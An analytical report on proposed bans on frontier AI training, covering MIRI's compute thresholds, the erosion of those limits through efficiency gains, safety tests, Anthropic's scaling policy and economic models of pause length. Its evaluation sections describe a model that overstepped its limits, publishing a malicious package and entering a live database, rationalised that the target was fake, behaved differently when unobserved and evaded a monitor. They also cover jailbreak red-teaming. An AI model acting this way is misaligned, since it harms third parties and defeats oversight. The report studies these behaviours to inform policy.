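On the supersonic ban's fiftieth anniversary, the economist Eli Dourado (2023) called it one of history's "most destructive acts of industrial vandalism". He had listened to simulated booms at NASA and thought even the loudest, perhaps five decibels quieter than Concorde's, was not that big a deal. But hearing a few booms in a simulator is poor evidence of how people would react to hearing them at home every day, and the Oklahoma City survey suggests that many would object. The FAA had good reason to protect those people in 1973. Its failure to set a boom limit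 in the following half-century is harder to defend, particularly since it had recognised from the start that speed was only a proxy for noise.

The case for caution in Switzerland is that farmers gave up little. Albert Rösti, the environment minister, defended the repeated extensions by arguing that older GM methods had not delivered what their developers promised (Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*). The 2012 report partly supports him. But a ban discourages breeders from developing crops for Swiss conditions, so low demand for existing crops does not prove that better ones would have been useless. Of the three bans, this one comes closest to deliberate caution, since parliament reconsidered it every few years and chose to continue it.

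None of these bans blocked much activity at first. American utilities ordered no reactors for decades after 1978, even in states that allowed them. Airlines bought only a handful of Concordes, which were expensive to run. Farmers in most of Europe grew few or no GM crops. Legislators and regulators could leave a ban alone for years because hardly anyone was waiting to use the technology. The renewed pressure in 2025 and 2026 came largely from competition and new demand. Developers of frontier AI already have hundreds of millions of users and strong rivals, so a ban on training would face that pressure from its first day.

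## What a ban on frontier AI training would forbid

Supporters of a ban fear the finished model, so developers need to know whether a training run is legal before they start it. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, so the most detailed proposal for a ban limits the amount of computation instead. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025 as a draft of an agreement that the United States and China would lead, and MIRI has since issued further versions. The ban would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which the drafters think could take decades.

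### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft's main limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance, and inspectors monitor it |
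| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval or monitoring |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |
| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Controlled or banned |
| Using existing models | Allowed |

The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The drafters chose 16 to fit the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models but would struggle to train a prohibited one.

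For a run in the middle band, the developer would send its code and an estimate of the total computation to a new Coalition Technical Body, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run. They could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if they found something alarming.

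The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is far below the frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a training run that size at about a million dollars. Two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much computation as the limit allows. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence.

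The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government would not have to prove what the developer intended.

### What people could still do

People could go on using existing models, however much computation went into them. The drafters allowed this because companies have published the weights of many such models and nobody could recall them. The ban on halons similarly stopped production but allowed use.

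Companies could also adapt an existing model, using up to 10²³ FLOP. Researchers could work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided the work did not make AI more capable in general. The Technical Body could make exceptions for some training runs, such as those for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations.

Data centres could keep operating under inspection. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would let a company run its existing model for customers but not train a successor.

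### Whether later versions changed the numbers

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same limits on training and chips. But under that version, a training run in the middle band counted as approved if the international agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. The November version requires the agency to approve the run, so delay or deadlock at the agency now stops a run instead of letting it through. A note in the November version's commentary, however, still describes reporting without approval.

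The training limits did not change in 2026. The May summary repeats all of them, and Scher and colleagues' July conference paper keeps the limits of 10²², 10²⁴ and 16 chips. Only the definition of a chip cluster changed, gaining a memory limit in April, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

A limit that stays the same on paper still becomes looser as developers learn to do more with each operation.

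### Why computation is only a proxy

MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but developers learn that only after training. They can estimate how much computation a run will use before it begins, and inspectors can check the amount by monitoring the chips. More computation also tends to produce a more capable model if the methods and data stay the same.

The capabilities that a given amount of training computation produces change over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. A regulator who ranked the two models by computation would probably have worried more about GPT-4.5, even though it is the weaker model.

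Frontier models may need less computation than outsiders assume. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A ban that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of these models. The draft's limit is a hundred times lower and would presumably have prohibited them.

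The supersonic speed limit, also a proxy, came to forbid harmless flights, which lengthened journeys unnecessarily. A limit on computation has the opposite problem. As developers learn to train more efficiently, they could build the dangerous models the limit was meant to prevent without exceeding it.

### How quickly the limit wears away

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. Scher and colleagues base their argument on this figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated the rate at about sixfold.

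To get that figure, they first combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

C = k ln F + b,

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k by comparing large and small models that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

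This estimate is rough because k comes from only three families of models. Across the three, the annual improvement could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold. But the central figures imply that limiting computation alone would have slowed progress only weakly. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that they would have gained about 0.3 with no increase in computation.

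Suppose a dangerous capability initially requires 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's main limit. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the requirement after t years is 10²⁴ ÷ rᵗ. It falls to 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, when rᵗ = 100, which takes t = log 100 ÷ log r years.

| Annual improvement | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
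| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |

After that, a developer could train the dangerous model without telling anyone. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish the job in a week, compared with two years at the start. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with the threefold rate, this would reduce the cost of a million-dollar run to roughly $3,300 after 4.2 years.

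Some of this erosion has probably happened already. At these rates, a 10²⁴ run in late 2026 could produce a model as capable as one that took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ a year earlier. That is about the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were above the limit when the drafters chose it. The drafters expected some erosion, since they imagined the agreement starting one or two years after they wrote it, and set the limit low partly for that reason.

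Neither rate is a forecast of what would happen under a ban. Developers could no longer test new methods in very large runs, which would probably slow them down. But progress before a ban may be speeding up. Researchers track it partly through pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and broadest stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss OpenAI published for its models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. More computation also lowers the loss, so this does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster, but it is a reason to doubt that a rate estimated from older models still holds.

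### Why the drafters would restrict research

The Technical Body could lower the limits as efficiency improved. If efficiency tripled each year, it would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after the first year and fewer than two after the second. By the third year, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues conclude that a ban without limits on research could last only a few years before ordinary computers became dangerous, unless inspectors were prepared to be draconian.

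They worry about sudden advances as well as steady improvement. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. The Technical Body might get no warning of another such invention. Somebody might also find a way to build AI without huge training runs.

The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, entirely new approaches to AI and ways of training outside monitored facilities. The Technical Body would classify each kind of restricted research as either banned or controlled, meaning that officials would monitor it. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. To enforce this, officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Even training runs in the middle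 band could use only methods on an approved list.

The drafters admit that this is controversial and say they do not like it either. Their closest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The rule came before the courts in 1979, when a magazine planned to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case, so nobody knows whether the US constitution allows such a rule for private research. AI methods are also far more widely known than bomb designs were.

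Officials would also find it hard to separate banned research from permitted research. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to train a model for drug discovery may have found a cheaper way to train any model. Officials would have to predict the result before the work was done, as with the 2026 policy on gain-of-function experiments. Some restricted work might also help with safety, since a researcher who wants to train AI differently has to study how training works.

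Critics also doubt that governments could enforce limits on small amounts of computation. Some think 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence if someone found the right method. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in under two hours, and no inspector would notice. These critics conclude that governments should plan for being unable to stop such training. The drafters could reply that this difficulty is why they want to stop anyone from finding the method.

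The arithmetic strongly supports the drafters' claim that a limit on computation would not stay effective for long by itself. There is much less evidence that governments could stop the research. Nuclear secrecy applied to weapons that also needed rare materials, whereas an AI researcher can describe a better training method in a few pages and send it anywhere.

### Limiting loss instead of computation

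In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss to decide how fast to advance. Each would promise not to cross a shared limit until it was better able to understand and monitor its models. The scheme would be voluntary, but a government could write the same limit into a ban.

Loss has a clear advantage over computation because it still reflects the result when a company finds a method that gets the same result from a third of the computation. For this reason, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called loss a better basis than computation alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

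But pretraining loss does not measure the effect of later training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for good answers and successful work. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned in its reply to Pachocki that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

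MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning towards its limits. A government could limit both computation and loss, so that a developer would have to get round both limits. The draft would still need its restrictions on research.

### Banning a capability

Legislators could instead ban models according to what they can do, for example any model that can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help, or one that can carry out AI research on its own. Such a rule would not weaken as training became more efficient. It would also spare harmless large models, such as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP only to forecast the weather, which the draft would prohibit unless the Technical Body made an exception.

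A developer may discover a prohibited capability only after training. By then the model exists, and someone could steal it or, if the drafters' fears are justified, it could escape. Companies can forecast a large model's loss from small experiments, but MIRI points out that nobody has a reliable way to predict a model's abilities from its loss. The loss forecasts also assume that methods and data will not change.

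Testing a model at intervals during training would reduce this risk, and the draft allows it in the middle band, but a test can miss an ability. If inspectors put a half-trained model on a sealed network and it fails to copy itself, it may be incapable of doing so, or it may need only better software tools or a little more training, which somebody could supply after the inspectors leave. The draft's definition of superintelligence is even harder to apply, because it refers to an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that.

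Automated AI research has no obvious starting point either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the end point, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached this stage, but that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Code is a poor measure of research, but the figure suggests that AI can take over much of the work long before it can do all of it. Legislators would have to decide how much automation a ban should allow.

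Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs. A ban could set a limit on that share, although the evidence would come from inside the companies. Outside testing is becoming more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

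A government could instead watch for sudden progress across many tests, but it would have to accept delays and mistakes. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

Automated research is also a problem for the draft's permission to keep using existing models. The drafters thought that the models of August 2025 probably could not speed up the development of superintelligence much just by running. But the owner of a model that could do AI research could use it to look for cheaper training methods without starting a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, with much more intrusive monitoring. The later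 a ban begins, the more likely it is to leave such a model in use.

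## Whether a safe way to train frontier AI can be specified

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict training until developers know how to build superintelligence safely. A developer could try to show this by using a design that rules out the danger from the start, or by training a model in the usual way and then showing that it passes a test. Researchers have proposed several designs and tests, and some work well for part of the problem.

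### Mathematical guarantees

The most ambitious idea is to prove that an AI system cannot do certain things. Finke takes a 2023 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro as representative. They would train a neural network, use software to extract the algorithm it has learned, and turn this into an ordinary program. The program would come with a proof that it meets a list of safety requirements, and a computer could check the proof before running the program.

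Engineers can already prove that some small programs do what their specifications require. In 2009 a team in Australia finished such a proof for the core of an operating system, which is several thousand lines of code. Researchers can also prove limited facts about small neural networks, such as that no slight change to a particular photograph will change the label a network gives it. But nobody can yet extract the whole algorithm from the billions of weights in a frontier model.

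The requirements are also hard to write. An engineer can prove that a traffic-light controller never shows green in both directions because that requirement has an exact meaning, but "does not help anyone build a weapon" has no exact meaning. A proof about the outside world also needs a mathematical description of that world. If the description leaves out the possibility that an AI could bribe a guard, the proof can be correct and the system still dangerous. Better theorem-proving software helps with the proof, but people still have to decide what it should prove. Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach.

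### Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, it might estimate a 20 per cent chance that a new drug will damage the liver, without aiming to promote or prevent the drug's sale.

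Bengio also wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. People would have to choose the limit and say what counts as harm, but they could do so in ordinary language.

The 2025 paper was a research plan and did not test the idea on a large model. Bengio founded an organisation, LawZero, to develop the design. A user could still turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking which step is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out each answer. Accurate answers about poisons would also help poisoners as much as doctors. Developers would still need a test to show that training had produced a pure predictor.

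### Systems built for one task

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) gave a system trained only to play chess as an example of AI that obviously poses no risk of catastrophe. Narrow systems can also be very useful. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. An inspector has little reason to worry that AlphaFold will deceive its operators, because it learned from protein data and outputs only predicted shapes.

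A safe substitute for frontier AI therefore already exists for some uses. But a company that wants one assistant to write software, read contracts and answer customers can't use a protein predictor instead. Similarly, spray cans could do without CFCs long before refrigerators could.

Some narrow systems are dangerous too. In 2022 researchers at a drug-discovery company reported that they had reversed the scoring in software that normally steered away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours the software generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. A system trained only to do AI research would also be narrow, and could help build the models that a ban is meant to prevent.

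### Models that people can fully explain

Some researchers hope to list all of a model's "features", the distinct concepts that combine to produce its output. With a complete list, an inspector could look for features that amounted to deceiving the user. Finke suggests that an agreement could require a capable model whose outputs such a list explains, but researchers have not agreed on how to tell when a list is complete.

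Existing tools are far from this. In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of several models that had attacked real companies' systems during security exercises. One of its tools translates a model's internal activity into a paragraph of English. The investigators asked one model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It indicated in 225 answers that it would not, but it continued with the task in 210 of those, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

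The tool found consistent signs of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210 answers. It found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The tool was probably detecting something, but nobody knows whether the other 200 contained no rationalisation or the tool missed it. Anthropic warns that the tool can also produce made-up explanations.

### A test of resistance to misuse

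Testers don't need to understand a model to find out how hard it is to misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could get information about weapons out of one of Anthropic's models. The researchers added two classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden. One checked the user's message, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it and could cut it off partway. The researchers trained both on examples generated from written rules, which allowed, for instance, an explanation of school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

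The researchers invited 405 people to attack this system and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with roughly the same detail.

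Few AI safety tests state the task, the effort and the pass mark so clearly, and a regulator could use one like this much as other agencies use measurable industrial limits. But six detailed answers are a lot of dangerous information, and the prototype also refused many harmless requests. The researchers then built an improved version for a smaller model. With it, the model refused more than 95 per cent of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by about 24 per cent.

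Finke cautions that a popular model faces far more than a few thousand hours of attempts, and that when anyone could take part in a later challenge, several people got harmful answers to every question within five days. Developers can repair the system and test it again. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented a successor that British and American government testers had also attacked. A pass therefore shows only that a particular group of attackers failed after a certain amount of effort. It also applies only to people who use the model through the company's product, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

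### Evaluations for dangerous behaviour

It is harder to test whether a model will do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's September investigation covered four incidents, all from exercises in which a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve secret information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a company's live database.

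Anthropic's pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. Throughout the Mythos 5 incident, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Investigators later took the evidence it had seen and showed it, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems, while the original had clearly recognised this for only 1 per cent. Hints that the target was real made little difference to the model's actions. In replays where it was told so unambiguously, it did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

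Anthropic then built a simulation of the exercise and tested its newer models in it too. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rates are some evidence that the newer models are safer, but they are hard to interpret because in every harmful run the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, which it was. The newer models scored better partly because they were less likely to conclude that the exercise was fake. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real internet.

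Safety researchers worry even more about a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. The investigation did not find this, but Mythos 5's answers did depend on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see.

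Monitoring had a related weakness. One of Anthropic's programs for reviewing transcripts flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the program to treat everything as unreal. When the investigators hid the reasoning, the program flagged about half. To avoid the same mistake, Bengio's guardrail would have to judge an action without relying on the agent's account of it.

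One test was able to pick out a model with a known fault. In a simulation that copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight released models carried out the attack, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. Detecting a known fault is easier, however, than finding one that nobody suspects.

An earlier decision about Mythos 5 shows how alignment tests can favour the right version of a model too weakly to change which one is released. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse on the tests, but the gap was no bigger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the training a mistake.

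### Safety cases

A safety case combines such evidence into an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI model, the developer might start by claiming that the model will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the knowledge, or that safeguards keep users from accessing it.

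The first argument gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

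A developer then has to rely on safeguards, for which a resistance test is useful, or on evidence about how the model tends to behave. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests how a developer might argue that a model will not sabotage its work. The developer could restrict what the model can reach, monitor it, show that it cannot do lasting damage unnoticed, and offer evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. But Anthropic expects that advanced AI might do much of the research behind such an argument and could manipulate the evidence. It also accepts that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and recommends that outside bodies decide. Those bodies would still face the gaps in testing that the Mythos 5 incident exposed.

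### A promise to pause before the safeguards existed

Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to plan for safeguards that nobody could yet describe. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. The company's models were then at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own.

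Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for a safety level. If a model in training came close to the next level, the company would pause training until it had defined that level and put the level's containment measures in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. It committed to writing the tests for that level before it trained an ASL-3 model, and compared this approach to building an aeroplane while flying it. Anthropic said in its announcement that the safeguards might depend on unsolved research problems. It could therefore meet part of the exit condition by writing a document, but might need a scientific discovery to meet the rest.

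In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dangerous abilities don't naturally come in separate levels. Two months later the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards. That month's version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy's second version had an exception, which let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent protections.

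On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. It said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the science of testing was too immature, and that governments had moved slowly. It also said that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement, and cited a RAND report's finding that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

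Its other main reason was that if a careful developer stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's new policy keeps two conditional promises to delay, which apply only to models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic clearly leads its rivals, it will wait until it has a strong safety argument. It will also wait if all its rivals at that level of capability can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot yet match their precautions. By July 2026 it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

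Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas the risk reports Anthropic now publishes rely largely on self-assessment. They still conclude that it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep one the company would not follow. They also note Anthropic's argument that the threat of a pause had given it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold.

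The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, but the missing definitions probably mattered as well. The company built and deployed the ASL-3 safeguards it had described in detail, including the classifiers, but gave up its promise for higher levels before anyone could test it. ASL-3 was also cheaper and easier to meet, so we cannot tell from one company's history which difference was decisive. Still, a company can withdraw more easily from a requirement that nobody has written, because nobody can point to the part it failed to meet.

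Philstar (2026) reported in June that Anthropic now wants companies in several countries to be able to pause together under rules they can verify. In July, Fortune (2026) reports, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

### Which risks have a test

Supporters of case-by-case approval can point to real successes. A regulator could approve a protein predictor because of its design, or a general model because it fails even easy tests of dangerous ability. For riskier models, the regulator could require safeguards that have passed a resistance test. Anthropic calculates that its cybersecurity classifiers, which it leaves off during such exercises, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also thinks current training methods can probably correct the particular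 faults it found. Regulators approve medicines on imperfect evidence too, and withdraw them if problems appear.

Withdrawal works for a medicine because doctors can stop prescribing it, but it might not work for a model that had escaped human control. Opponents of case-by-case approval argue that no present test would detect a model that behaves well until it has the chance to escape. The Mythos 5 incident supports their argument, because Anthropic's tests missed a less serious fault in a model that made no attempt to hide what it did. The company says that designing tests that reliably predict behaviour in actual use is an open research problem, and it expects the problem to get harder as models learn to recognise tests. These tests also come too late to approve a training run before it starts.

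The two sides are largely right about different risks. Single-task systems belong under *substitute known* wherever a narrow tool can do the job, although those that design chemicals or organisms need their own checks. Misuse through a company's product is close to *test known*, because testers can measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat, as long as they repeat the test when attackers learn new methods. Misuse of stolen or published weights is further from *test known*, because whoever has the weights can remove the safeguards, and tests of dangerous knowledge no longer give clear results.

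Loss of control belongs under *test missing*. Because it is the main risk that MIRI's ban is meant to prevent, frontier AI training as a whole stays there too. Researchers could begin to change this by repeatedly and correctly predicting how new models will misbehave before they do so in the real world. It would have been a start if Anthropic had predicted Mythos 5's behaviour from its tests before the model reached PyPI.

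## How long a ban is worth keeping when its end is unknown

A government that banned frontier AI training would have to decide each year whether to keep waiting for a safe way to do it. Waiting another year delays benefits such as new medicines, and is worthwhile only if people learn something useful in the meantime. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, and some have recently applied their methods to AI.

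### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), is about developments that cannot be undone. Suppose a dam built now would earn 10 in the first decade. In the second, it would have a 90 per cent chance of earning 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 200, because the flooded valley turns out to have held something valuable. Building now is worth 10 + 90 − 20 = 80 on average. Building a decade later, with no new information, is worth 90 − 20 = 70, so a planner who expects to learn nothing builds now.

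If biologists will have surveyed the valley by then, the planner can wait and build only if the results are good, which makes waiting worth 90. The extra 20 is the *quasi-option value*, the benefit of being able to use information that arrives before an irreversible choice. But if the dam earned 30 in its first decade, building now would be worth 100, and the planner should build without waiting.

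This reasoning depends on whether the information can be obtained without development. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call learning independent if it can and dependent if it can't. Biologists can study a valley's plants without flooding it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, though a few exploratory wells may be enough.

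### What economists have concluded about AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that could spread to every sector of the economy but might lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors using the technology will be unable to give it up. In their example there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40.

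The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm. If it raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Under the model's assumptions, the damage grows with the technology's power and exceeds its benefits, so a more powerful technology should spread more slowly. If the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

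Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but accept that people might learn more from early use, or that early use might add to the risk. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that some companies already use, but much less plausible for an AI model that nobody has trained. Their result therefore supports a slow roll-out better than it supports a ban on training.

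In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long to run a risky AI before switching it off. He assumes that while it runs, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year and humanity faces a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, a risk he made up for illustration. In his model, people should keep the AI running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. That value is now about 6 for an average American, and it rises as people get richer.

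In Jones's model, how long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another common assumption, in which the benefit shrinks faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, growth is only five times the risk, and they should never switch the AI on. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would also make them live longer.

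Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added a pause during which safety research lowers the risk. A six-month pause that cut the annual risk by 5 or 10 per cent was worthwhile in only a few cases, because it also postponed the growth. Houlden later found a coding error in a separate table of ideal pause lengths, and correcting it revealed worthwhile pauses that were missing from the table.

### A simple model of a ban

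A simpler model can illustrate what the length of a ban depends on. Suppose each year of the ban costs b. Lifting it carries a probability p of a loss L, and research during the ban reduces that probability at a rate of r a year. The expected cost of a ban lasting t years is

b·t + p·L·exp(−r·t).

One more year costs b and reduces the expected loss by about r·p·L·exp(−r·t). The ban should last until these two amounts are equal, which happens at

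t = ln(r·p·L / b) / r

if r·p·L is greater than b. Otherwise the best length is zero, because even the first year of research is worth no more than it costs.

Let b = 1, p = 0.1 and L = 1,000, so that the loss is as bad as a thousand years of the ban. The expected loss from lifting the ban at once is then 100. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for AI. The last column shows the best length if future harms, including those of the ban itself, are discounted by 3 per cent a year.

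| Rate of safety progress (r) | Best length | Risk when the ban ends | Expected cost | Best length with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 years | 0.2% | 10 | 8 years |
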